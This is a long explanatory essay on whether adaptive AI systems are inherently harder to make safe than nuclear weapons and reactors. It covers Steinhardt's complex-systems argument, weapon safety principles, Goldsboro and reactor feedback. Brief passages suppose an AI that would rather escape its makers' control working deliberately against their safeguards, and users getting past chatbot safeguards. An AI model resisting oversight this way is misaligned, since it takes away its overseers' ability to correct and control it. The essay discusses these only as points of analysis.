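# Whether complex adaptive systems are inherently harder to make safe than reactors and bombs

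## What is being claimed, and about which systems

Engineers have worked on preventing accidents with nuclear weapons and reactors since before the first reactor ran in 1942. They start from a fixed design, list the ways it could fail, add safeguards, and present the evidence to a regulator or military authority before the machine goes into use. Several artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that such methods will not be enough for advanced AI, because an AI system learns, and the people and programs around it respond to what it does, while a reactor stays more or less as designed. In some ways an AI system therefore resembles a market or an ecosystem more than a power station, and the researchers' reasoning also applies to systems other than computers.

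### Two kinds of system

A complex adaptive system is a system of many interacting parts that change in response to one another and to their surroundings. City traffic is an example, since each driver chooses a route partly based on where the other drivers are. Ant colonies, stock markets and ecosystems are others. A static artefact is a built thing, such as a wristwatch, bicycle or coffee machine, whose design and rules of behaviour stay fixed after approval, apart from wear and deliberate modification.

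Static artefacts can have many parts. Dan Hendrycks (2025) writes in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* that a watch may be complicated without being complex, because someone can describe its whole mechanism and predict what it will do. In a coffee machine, one part grinds the beans and another froths the milk. An ant colony doesn't divide its work this way. No single forager can find food, judge it, break it up and carry it home. Many ants do a little of each job, and losing a few of them barely affects the colony.

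### The argument from complex systems

The most compact version of the case comes from Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *Complex systems are hard to control*. Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher, and his argument has three premises:

1. Deep neural networks, the layered programs behind current AI, are complex adaptive systems. Their interacting parts are the layers and the weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
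2. Feedback loops and emergent behaviour make complex adaptive systems resist control or distort its effects.
3. The standard remedies of engineering, which he gives as reliability, modularity and redundancy, do not cure this.

He concludes that traditional engineering thinking is not sufficient for making deep learning systems safe.

A feedback loop is an effect that acts back on its own cause, damping it (negative feedback) or amplifying it (positive feedback). For example, a city builds highways to relieve congestion, but the new roads attract new drivers and the jams come back worse than before. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that is hard to predict by studying its parts separately, as when a park brings in a predator to thin out an invasive species and the predator eats the native ones too.

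Steinhardt discloses that OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted these examples, each of which is a few sentences long and has no figures. They show that an intervention can misfire, but not how often that happens or how the second and third attempts go. A commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that a feedback loop also carries information back to whoever is in charge, so a city that keeps trying should learn something from each failure.

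Steinhardt's case against the engineer's remedies is uneven. On reliability, his example is a public campaign that spreads a well-tested message through every channel and provokes a backlash. On modularity, the division of a system into parts with limited contact, he points to the branches of the US government, which have adapted to one another and found ways past their original limits. The same commenter asks how much worse things would have gone without the separation, a fair question that the post does not answer. On redundancy, his example is a city that redirects traffic from one street, only for drivers to fill the streets nearby. There, spare routes inside the system defeat the intervention. An engineer's backup, such as a second cooling pump, is a spare safeguard, and the traffic example does not show that it would fail.

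Hendrycks, a former doctoral student of Steinhardt's who developed the complex-systems view of AI safety with Thomas Woodside, explains more carefully why studying the parts is not enough. Hendrycks argues that it works in two situations. In a bicycle, the parts act on one another in a short chain that anyone can trace. A box of gas has some 10²³ particles, far too many to trace, but they move independently enough that their averages give the pressure and temperature. A complex system has too many parts to trace, and they depend on one another too much for averages to describe the system. Neural networks seem to be complex in this sense. In a network that recognises cats, later layers pick out higher-level features than earlier ones, but researchers mostly cannot find a single neuron for whiskers. Many neurons together detect each feature, and many of those neurons also respond to several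 unrelated features.

The argument risks being circular, a problem the commenter under Steinhardt's post also raises. Hendrycks defines complex systems as those whose emergent features cannot, in practice, be derived from analysing isolated parts, which makes them hard to predict by definition. Steinhardt defines them by interaction and adaptation, which leaves open whether they are hard to predict, so the claim that they are hard to make safe needs evidence.

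### The comparison with nuclear weapons

*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's web supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, lists ten differences between nuclear weapons and smarter-than-human AI. Half of them concern the technology itself. A nuclear weapon is not smarter than humanity, does not replicate or improve itself, and makes no plans of its own. It is also hard to reproduce, and nobody who builds one in a laboratory can deploy 100,000 copies a week later. Bombs are also more predictable, since their designers can estimate the explosive power in advance and know how concentrated the fissile material must be to start a chain reaction. The scale of the damage also differs, since most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors to rebuild.

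The last three are about people. No venture-backed companies are multiplying the world's nuclear stockpile by ten every year, physicists do not divide into camps over whether nuclear explosions are bad, and world leaders work hard to avoid nuclear war. These may all be true, but a change in law or opinion could alter them without any change in the technology, so they are weak evidence of anything inherent. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) stresses that tens of firms develop AI, that no physical line like uranium enrichment separates its peaceful from its harmful uses, and that nobody can recall a model after its open release. These differences make AI harder to govern, but they would also apply to a static program that anyone could download, so they too are weak evidence about what is inherent to complex adaptive systems.

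Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that AI could be the easier problem in one respect. Nobody can choose the physics that governs a reactor, whereas people who knew exactly what they were doing could make many choices about how an AI thinks. They add that nobody is anywhere near such understanding. They also dispute the suggestion that repeated attempts will teach us control. After a reactor explosion the rest of the world can do better next time, but they hold that humanity gets only one try with superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about AI safety depends on whether that is right.

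### How strong a claim

"Inherently harder to make safe" can mean that safety is impossible in principle, that present methods cannot achieve it, or that it takes more resources in practice.

The best-known impossibility claim grew out of a reactor accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued afterwards that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can interact in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects the others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this unnecessarily pessimistic. Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify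 the system or loosen the coupling. They can limit harm without knowing every cause of it, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats without first listing all the ways a ship might sink.

Adaptation alone does not make control impossible either. *Online Control in Population Dynamics* (2024) provides a mathematical counterexample. It presents a controller for changing populations and proves a near-optimal bound on its regret, the gap between its total loss and that of the best rule in a comparison class, chosen with hindsight. The bound holds for populations that follow a certain family of linear equations, and the comparison is only with linear rules, so the controller may do badly where every such rule does badly. These populations are also very different from a language model.

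Steinhardt best fits the "beyond present methods" reading, because he goes on to propose remedies, including high-quality oversight from the start of training, models with limited aims, greater diversity among deployed models, and a willingness not to build certain systems at all. Difficulty of this kind can be temporary. Nancy Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, recalls the high-pressure steam engines of the early nineteenth century, whose boilers often exploded. Safety devices did not help, because engineers did not fully understand what went on inside a boiler. Once they did, after mid-century, accident rates fell rapidly. Hendrycks similarly concedes that complexity can belong to our understanding of a system rather than to the system itself. Superconductivity looked irreducibly complex until physicists found they could explain it by treating electrons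 in pairs. If neural networks turned out to have a similarly simple explanation, it would have been wrong to call them inherently harder to make safe.

The mildest claim, and probably the easiest to defend, is that making a complex system safer means giving up some performance, and somebody has to decide how much. According to Dulac and colleagues, simpler and less tightly coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, with some loss of functionality and efficiency. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors with few contacts between them and kept ample space between aircraft.

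### Four properties that the claim runs together

People arguing about complex adaptive systems tend to conflate complexity, opacity, adaptation and the pursuit of goals, but a system can have one of these without the others.

A system can be complex, in the sense of having interactions its designers did not foresee, without being adaptive. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer was programmed to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all controls as they were. A catalyst had just been added, and the computer was starting to increase the cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It therefore left the water at a trickle, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air. Every component had worked to specification, and the program had not changed.

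A system is opaque if nobody can tell how it produces its behaviour by inspecting its internals. Trained AI differs from conventional software in this respect. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), software safety methods rely on a control structure that humans have explicitly programmed, and training does not produce one. But a network that sorts photographs and never changes after training is just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

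Adaptation can be easy to understand, and it can help keep a system under control. Honeybees keep a hive between 32 and 36 °C through negative feedback, fanning their wings and fetching more water when it warms up. Adaptation can also defeat attempts at control without any planning, as when bacteria evolve resistance to a drug.

Pursuing goals is a separate property, and some of Steinhardt's examples blur it. He writes that during parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, society seemed to have a "goal" of holding the virus's reproduction number near 1, because people grew careless when cases fell and careful when they rose. This is a feedback loop with no aim behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger claim in mind when they say that nuclear weapons make no plans. They mean that an AI that would rather not be under its makers' control could deliberately work against their safeguards. There is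 plenty of evidence for unexpected interactions, but it is not by itself evidence for this kind of deliberate resistance.

### Where an AI system adapts

A neural network adapts most obviously during training, which adjusts its weights to reduce error. Nobody decides in advance which part of the network will do what, and Hendrycks likens the result to self-organisation. But most training happens before release. A frozen model, whose weights no longer change in use, looks much like a static artefact. This is a problem for Steinhardt's first premise, because he says the weights and layers are what adapt.

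A model whose weights are frozen can still change its behaviour within a conversation or task. For example, a language model will shift its answers to match a few worked examples in its instructions. Some models also go on learning from new data as it arrives, and Hendrycks sees strong incentives to build more of them, because retraining is expensive and a frozen model's knowledge goes out of date.

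Finally, the system's surroundings adapt to it. Users look for prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. A program that ranks advertisements by clicks also influences those clicks, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top. If the program underestimates that effect, it may keep a poor advertisement in first place indefinitely.

Nuclear plants are not static either, because even if the hardware is, the organisation that runs it has always been a complex adaptive system. Leveson treats any hazardous installation, together with its staff, managers and regulators, as "not a static design" but a process that keeps adapting, often towards lower cost and thinner safety margins. Studies have repeatedly found that operators modify their instructions, even in nuclear power plants.

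Steinhardt considers the objection to his analogy that traders in a market and animals in an ecosystem each adapt for themselves, whereas the artificial neurons in a network are not adaptive agents. He answers that groups of neurons might come to act as agents even if single neurons do not, much as a compulsion in the human brain can produce reasons to continue it and resist treatment. He adds that the network is part of a larger complex adaptive system, which includes users, companies and other AI systems that do adapt.

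The answer from compulsions is a conjecture, and the comparison with the brain is only partly helpful because a living brain keeps rewiring itself, unlike a frozen model. The answer from surroundings is solid, but it proves less than Steinhardt needs because highways and power stations have adaptive surroundings too. In 2023 he wrote that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks, but that he expected them to arise.

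### What nuclear safety engineering takes for granted

The general contrast between adaptive and static systems is too vague to settle much about which are harder to make safe. It becomes testable when broken down into five relevant assumptions that nuclear safety engineers make about the systems they work on.

1. **Failures can be listed.** In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts write out sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and give each a probability and a consequence. A sequence that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total.
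2. **Safe behaviour can be stated.** A weapon must not detonate without authorisation, whatever fire or crash it meets. Engineers can check a design against a sentence like that. It is much less clear what the corresponding sentence would be for an AI that gives advice, writes software and carries out plans.
3. **Evidence can be had before use.** Hendrycks thinks that some hazards of AI will come to light only through trial and error, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that with superintelligence the first serious error would be the last. If both are right, developers need the evidence before they can get it.
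4. **The approved system is the one that runs.** A licence for a reactor design is worth something because the design does not rewrite itself afterwards.
5. **Safeguards fail independently.** If each of three barriers fails once in a hundred demands, and the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely, all three fail together once in a million. A single cause that defeats all three at once can bring that back to one in a hundred, and so can an opponent who has learned how they work.

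## How nuclear weapons are kept from detonating by accident

A nuclear weapon in the US stockpile has to detonate when the president orders it and at no other time. Weapons engineers call this requirement "always/never". It is unusually clear, but its two halves conflict, because every switch that blocks an accidental detonation is another part that could fail when the order comes. In the late 1950s, for example, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, wanted an extra switch on ballistic missile warheads, and the Army objected that it would make the warheads less reliable (Jason Weaver, *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, 2014).

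Accidental nuclear detonation was fairly easy to prevent in the earliest weapons. Crews kept the fissile core, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. A crash could set off the bomb's chemical explosive, but there was no core for the explosion to compress. In the late 1950s designers moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which leave the factory with the core already inside the explosive. These need less maintenance and can be carried on missiles, where nobody can insert a core in flight. From then on, safety depended largely on switches that kept electrical energy away from the detonators.

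### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons of TNT. The first bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its normal arming sequence on the way down. A single switch in the "safe" position kept the firing signal from the explosive. The second bomb fell freely and broke up on impact. Its high-voltage battery never started, but the crash turned the indicator on its safety switch to "armed" while wrecking the electrical contacts, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified records.

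In 1969, Sandia engineer Parker Jones reviewed the accident and found that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of the first bomb's four safety mechanisms. That left what he called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the country and a catastrophe. The switch was not very trustworthy, because it ran on a 28-volt signal from the aircraft and a short circuit in a disintegrating bomber could have moved it. Weapons were already known to have flown with the switch enabled because of shorted wires or human error. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports that Jones concluded this type of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert, the practice of keeping nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock.

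Four safeguards gave less protection than the number suggests, because several steps in the arming sequence were designed to happen when the bomb left the aircraft and fell, and an accidental drop produces much the same sensor readings as a deliberate one. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, lists this among the main lessons of Goldsboro. He adds that one accident can combine fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity, and that designers should assume these occur in the worst possible order. In 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing the weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

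Donnell counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. This record is weak evidence of safety, though military officials often cited it as reassurance. Even if all 32 accidents had fully tested a weapon's safety, the result would be statistically compatible with a chance of detonation as high as one in eleven per accident. Many were not full tests, because the bomb had no core.

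### The Walske criteria

The military had numerical safety requirements before 1968, but they were ambiguous. A typical one limited the probability of premature detonation to one in a million, but it was unclear whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Estimates of the actual risk also varied widely. Weaver mentions one early study that estimated a one-in-ten-million chance of a stored weapon exploding over its lifetime, but a one-in-five chance per decade of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion once crews loaded the weapons onto aircraft.

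Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, worried about how such figures would look if someone multiplied them out. William Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, an insider's history, reproduces the arithmetic. If the limit was one in a million per weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the national risk was

10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 10⁻², or one in a hundred.

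No politician would accept that. On 14 March 1968 Walske issued new standards, and he also required "one-point safety". All three rules remain in force, and the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) words them roughly as follows:

- **Normal conditions.** Before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
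- **Accidents.** Before it receives the enabling signals, the probability must not exceed one in a million per credible accident.
- **One-point safety.** If the chemical explosive goes off from a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

For 10,000 weapons, the first rule limits the national risk to about one in 100,000. The second assumes an accident has happened, so designers can't meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. One-point safety matters because a weapon of this kind works by squeezing its core evenly from all sides, and a fire or crash is likely to start the explosion in one place. The weapon's geometry should then make the squeeze too uneven to produce a significant nuclear yield.

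### The burned boards

Sandia set up a safety department in 1968, with Stevens in charge, and it soon found that nobody could calculate whether a weapon met the new standards. Too few weapons had been in accidents to give useful statistics. Analysts produced fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident, and some of these gave probabilities below one in ten billion with no data to support the inputs. Stevens's staff tried to find out how many ways an electrical system could fail dangerously. To avoid classification problems, they drew a circuit resembling a weapon's, labelled it an electric stove, and analyzed it on Sandia's fastest scientific computer. The circuit had far too many failure paths for anyone to examine.

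Sandia also began heating and damaging real components. The experiments contradicted earlier designers' assumptions that in an accident soldered joints would come apart, or that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Stevens reports that every plastic the laboratory tested from around circuit boards charred and began to conduct electricity within some range of time and temperature. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact or a stray current could force a switch closed. Sandia showed the charred hardware to its own managers and to visiting Pentagon officials, who came to know the presentation as the "Burned-Board Briefing". One damaged board was of a type used in a weapon that had just gone into production, so Sandia had production halted, recalled the five or so finished units and added fuses.

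A nuclear weapon's design stays fixed in storage, but a fire can in effect rewire the weapon so that it no longer matches the circuit diagram the engineers approved. The assumption that the approved system is the one that runs could therefore fail in the conditions where it matters most.

Stevens says his group responded by asking whether a weapon in a fire would behave as they had predicted, rather than how it would behave. That meant adding a few parts whose response to heat, shock and electricity was simple enough to predict, and making safety depend on those parts rather than on the rest of the circuit. The group had the basic idea by mid-1969, and it became the scheme now known as Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

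### Barriers, strong links and weak links

The first principle is isolation. Designers put the parts needed for detonation, such as the detonators and their firing circuits, inside an exclusion region, a space enclosed by a robust barrier that keeps out electrical energy from lightning, power lines or damaged wiring.

A completely closed barrier would make the weapon useless, so the barrier needs a gateway for the arming signals. The second principle, incompatibility, applies to this gateway. The gateway is a strong link, a mechanical switch that allows energy through only after it receives a "unique signal", a complex pattern of long and short electrical pulses. Engineers choose a pattern that lightning, static or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce, and a wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. By contrast, the switch at Goldsboro operated on 28 volts, which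 was available all over the aircraft. A modern firing system has two strong links. A person has to enter the signal for one, because the weapon does not store it. The signal for the other often comes from sensors that check whether the weapon is following its expected flight path.

No barrier or switch can survive every fire, so weapons also rely on a third principle, inoperability. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early and irreversibly in an accident, often because it contains a material that melts well before the barriers and strong links give way. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler that melts to let the water out. Engineers speak of a "thermal race" between the two kinds of link, in which the weak link must fail first. Ideally the two links sit side by side,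 so that both are exposed to the same heat.

Wolfgang describes how the scheme works in two accidents. In the first, a vehicle carrying a warhead crashes and brings down a power line. The crash destroys an ordinary internal safety switch, but both strong links still work and keep the current out. The weak link is intact, so safety depends entirely on the strong links. In the second, the vehicle's fuel also catches fire. The strong links eventually soften and can no longer be relied on, but by then the weak link has melted and the weapon can't detonate even if current gets through.

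These features are passive, meaning they are already in their safe state and need no power, sensor or decision to get there. They are also fail-safe, meaning damage is supposed to leave them safe. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, contrasts a physical barrier with a car's air bag, which works only if something triggers it.

The links and barriers do not block every route to an explosion. Brewer distinguishes "front door" energy, which comes from the weapon's own firing supply or a compatible source inside it, from "side door" energy, which operates the detonation system in some other way. Heat or impact can also set off the chemical explosive directly, through the "back door", which a locked switch cannot prevent. Protection then comes from one-point safety and, in some weapons, from an insensitive explosive that is much harder to set off by accident.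 Not every weapon uses insensitive explosive, because it is heavier and bulkier than the conventional kind.

### Multiplying the probabilities

A fourth principle, independence, is where the very small numbers come from. A switch that fails once in a million accidents is close to impossible to build and even harder to verify. A switch that fails once in a thousand is more manageable, and if two such switches fail independently, their probabilities multiply:

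- Two subsystems: 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.
- Three subsystems: 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

US designers therefore normally use three safety subsystems. In everyday storage and handling, all three should work, which keeps the chance of detonation to the one in a billion that Walske asked for. In an accident, designers assume one will fail and rely on the two they have built to survive it, which keeps the chance to one in a million.

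Without independence the calculation changes quickly. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

If one in every hundred failures of the first strong link has a cause that also disables the second, the probability that the second fails when the first has failed rises from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The combined probability rises to about one in 100,000, ten times the limit. To stay near one in a million, the engineers have to be confident that no more than about one in a thousand failures of the first link has a shared cause. The safety estimate therefore depends as much on the switches being independent as on the quality of either switch, and independence is harder to test.

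A crash or fire can cause a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. In *Chasing the Black Swan*, Malcolm Jones (2023) of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment warns that an accident may strike every barrier at once. He prefers barriers based on fundamentally different concepts, followed by different applications of the same concept, different engineering, and then different materials. He keeps software and microelectronics out of the main safety argument. He ranks procedures last because two people who check each other's work are seldom truly independent. Brewer's list of methods also includes separate design teams and outside reviewers who look for hidden connections between the designs.

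Malcolm Jones argues that each added barrier makes the weapon more complex and the barriers harder to keep independent, so he prefers a few strong barriers to many weaker ones. This partly supports Perrow's point about redundancy, but Jones concludes that designers should keep the safety parts simple rather than expect an accident.

### Why the numbers are argued rather than measured

Nobody could test whole weapons in enough accidents to show that they meet these standards. Donnell writes that it is "impossible to test-in safety". Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that one subsystem's chance of failure is at most one in a thousand, and only for one set of conditions. Wolfgang estimates that directly verifying a chance of one in a million would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the weapons programme would ever make.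 Britain has had no major nuclear weapon safety event, but Malcolm Jones says it has had far too few successful weapon lifetimes to prove compliance.

The engineers rely instead on an argument from physics and chemistry, supported by computer models and by tests on components and larger assemblies. A material melts at the same temperature whether the fire started in a fuel tank or a cargo hold. If the weak link reliably fails well before the strong link, the designers don't need to know which accident will happen. Donnell defines "assured safety" as a design that is safe in any accident, including accidents no one accounted for.

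In what Brewer calls the "inside out" approach, designers start with the simplest arrangement of parts that could be dangerous. They list the kinds of energy that could set it off and the ways that energy could arrive, then add the next component and do the same again. Far fewer kinds of energy can fire a detonator than there are ways for an aircraft to crash. The method works because the feared event is a single physical process with known requirements. To use it on an AI system, designers would need a comparably short account of what harmful behaviour requires.

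I would not put equal trust in all parts of this argument.

Engineers can check the specific claim that a weak link will fail before a strong link by testing a modest number of samples. The one-in-a-thousand figure for each subsystem rests much more on judgement, and multiplying three such figures does not make them more reliable. Brewer's slides describe nuclear safety as "asserted" on the basis of design principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. Sandia has a separate assessment department, with its own funding and managers, to challenge those assertions.

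### Castle Bravo

An argument that relies on physics instead of full-scale tests is only as reliable as the physics. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, a US hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with a force of 15 megatons. The designers had predicted five to six, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014), or six to seven, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020). The yield was also outside their expected range, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private reference site, gives as four to eight megatons.

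The bomb used a new solid fuel containing two forms of lithium. The designers had not realised how much the more abundant form, lithium-7, would add to the explosion. Fallout spread over about 7,000 square miles and overexposed an estimated 665 people in the Marshall Islands to radiation. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat some 80 miles away, and one of its 23 crew members died of radiation poisoning.

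Castle Bravo was a deliberate test, so strong and weak links would have made no difference. But its predicted yield was off by a factor of about two and a half, which qualifies Yudkowsky and Soares's point about calculating a weapon's power in advance. The burned boards are a more relevant warning for weapon safety. They involved everyday materials at temperatures that any fuel fire can reach, and the engineers had wrong assumptions about them until somebody ran the experiments.

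### The organisations around the weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory of inevitable accidents with the more optimistic view that well-run organisations can operate hazardous technology safely. He concluded that the history of US nuclear forces fitted Perrow's theory better. Weaver cites the book on the overconfidence of the early decades, when officials assumed that careful design and strict adherence to procedure were enough to prevent accidents.

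There is plenty of evidence of that overconfidence. In 1958 a briefer told President Eisenhower that the chance of a sealed-pit weapon detonating inadvertently "approaches zero". The National Security Archive (2022), drawing on Stevens's history, recounts that when Sandia staff promoted their new sensing devices as "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. In 1972 Walske discovered that the Army was applying his standard of one in a million per accident only to the warhead of an anti-missile system, and a weaker standard to the complete system. The review he ordered found that a single electrical fault could trigger the launch circuits of the Sprint missile. Some of the problems could not be fixed in time, so the Army had to leave each warhead unconnected until the missile was about to go into its silo.

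Errors with nuclear weapons continued after the Cold War. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly moved six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, where they sat unguarded for hours. The next year a maintenance crew in Wyoming found signs of a fire that had burned unnoticed in a missile silo five days earlier. Neither incident caused a detonation. Passive safeguards are valuable partly because they keep working when people make mistakes, though people still have to decide to install them.

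That took a long time. Walske's letter had relayed an informal assurance that the new standards would not increase development time or costs. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the government recommending that it retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others. Officials mostly asked for more studies. Two of them saw the burned boards and, according to Stevens, grew so angry that their comments "defied reason".

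A formal review in the mid-1970s could not establish how unsafe any given weapon was. Senior officials decided that gradual improvement was acceptable because no weapon had yet detonated by accident, reasoning that Sandia's engineers had rejected. Sandia then singled out four weapon types as "time urgent". The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but a 1987 Sandia history, summarised by the National Security Archive, still lists the same four types as a concern.

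Only half of the stockpile had the new design by 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended it. Wolfgang wrote in 2012 that all modern US weapon systems follow the design's principles. But the most recent accident in Weaver's account is the 1980 explosion of a Titan II missile in its Arkansas silo. The 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation therefore mostly involved weapons that lacked the full set of strong links, weak links and barriers, and they provide little evidence of how well the present design would perform in a real crash.

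## How reactors are kept under control, and how often they have failed

The switches and barriers in a nuclear weapon stop a chain reaction from starting by accident. A power reactor has to run a chain reaction for decades, so its designers must instead hold the reaction steady and keep the fuel cool after the reaction stops. Most of the serious accidents have come from cooling failures.

### Delayed neutrons

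When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, written k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the reaction holds steady, and engineers call the reactor critical. If k is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially.

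How fast it grows depends on how long a generation lasts. For values of k very close to 1,

period ≈ (neutron generation time) / (k − 1),

where the period is the time that power takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. *Changes In Reactor Power With Time* (2004), a chapter from a training course on Canada's CANDU reactors, supplies numbers for an example. Most neutrons are "prompt": they come out at the moment of fission, and in a CANDU each generation of them lasts about a thousandth of a second. But 0.65 per cent are "delayed". They come from the radioactive decay of fission fragments, and their average lifetime is almost 13 seconds. These few latecomers stretch the average generation to

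0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds.

Suppose k rises from 1 to 1.0005. The period is then

- 0.001 / 0.0005 = 2 seconds if all neutrons are prompt;
- 0.085 / 0.0005 = 170 seconds with the delayed neutrons included.

A reactor with only prompt neutrons would go from 60 to 99 per cent of full power in one second, about the time a fast shutdown system needs to take effect. Delayed neutrons slow the same rise to nearly a minute and a half, which an ordinary control system can handle easily.

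Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them. Without them, 100 neutrons in a steady reactor would become 99.35 in the next generation and 98.7 in the one after, so the reaction cannot sustain itself until the delayed neutrons arrive. Once k passes about 1.0065, the reactor is "prompt critical", which means that prompt neutrons alone can keep the reaction growing, without that delay. Operators can therefore control a growing reaction only while k is between 1 and that threshold, a band about 0.65 per cent wide.

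### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi and his colleagues at the University of Chicago were the first to work inside that band. On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court under a stadium stand, they brought a pile of graphite bricks and uranium to a k of 1.0006. The pile, known as Chicago Pile-1, had no cooling system, radiation shielding or containment building.

Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another part of the web supplement to their book. Fermi knew about delayed neutrons and knew that the reaction would grow exponentially. He announced beforehand which movement of the control rod would start a rise that would not level off. The radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, and he shut the pile down. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater", and that nobody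 can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a chain reaction.

The period formula shows how good the physics was. With the CANDU generation time, a k of 1.0006 gives a doubling time of about 100 seconds, close to the two minutes observed, though the two reactors are quite different. With prompt neutrons alone, the whole 16,000-fold rise would have taken about 16 seconds. (Accounts of the run do vary: Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) has the pile critical for only 4.5 minutes, which would make the rise much smaller.)

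Fermi's team had more safety procedures than this retelling suggests. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* describes an automatic control rod and an emergency rod hanging from a rope, which the physicist Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut with an axe. A "liquid-control squad" waited to flood the pile with a solution of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Each group rehearsed its part. These safeguards worked in different ways, as a weapons engineer would recommend today. Nobody needed them, though the automatic rod did slam in before lunch because someone had set its threshold too low. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* quotes Hilberry as saying he felt "silly as hell" holding the axe, because everyone knew the science would be all right. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore seem to be correct on the main point.

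According to the Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the physicists first built thirty smaller experimental piles, all with k below 1. The chain reaction in such a pile dies out, so a mistake in the theory would have caused an unexpected reading rather than a disaster. Measurements taken before the final pile was half built also corrected the design by indicating that it would go critical at a smaller size than planned. By the end, Fermi could predict the critical point almost to the brick. AI developers could learn in the same way only if they have systems that are too weak to do serious harm but still reveal how the dangerous ones will behave.

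Fermi also took a real risk. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an unknown effect, like the one that later surprised the designers of Castle Bravo, could have contaminated Chicago. The pile ran at about half a watt, which avoided many of the complications of a reactor powerful enough to be useful.

### Temperature feedback

In a commercial reactor, k changes as the reactor heats up. Designers try to make every such change a negative feedback, so that extra heat lowers k and slows the reaction. The fuel itself provides part of this feedback, because hot uranium-238 captures more neutrons without splitting.

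Most of the world's power reactors are also controlled partly by the ordinary water that cools them. The water acts as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons to speeds at which they are far more likely to cause fission. If the water boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the chain reaction stops. Like the weak links in a weapon, this mechanism needs no sensor, power supply or decision.

Strong negative feedback can make even prompt criticality harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a reactor explodes if k goes 0.65 per cent too far, but according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately go past that point. The special fuel heats up and brings k back down so fast that the reactor produces only a short pulse of power. What happens past that point depends on whether the feedback lowers k or raises it.

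### Chernobyl

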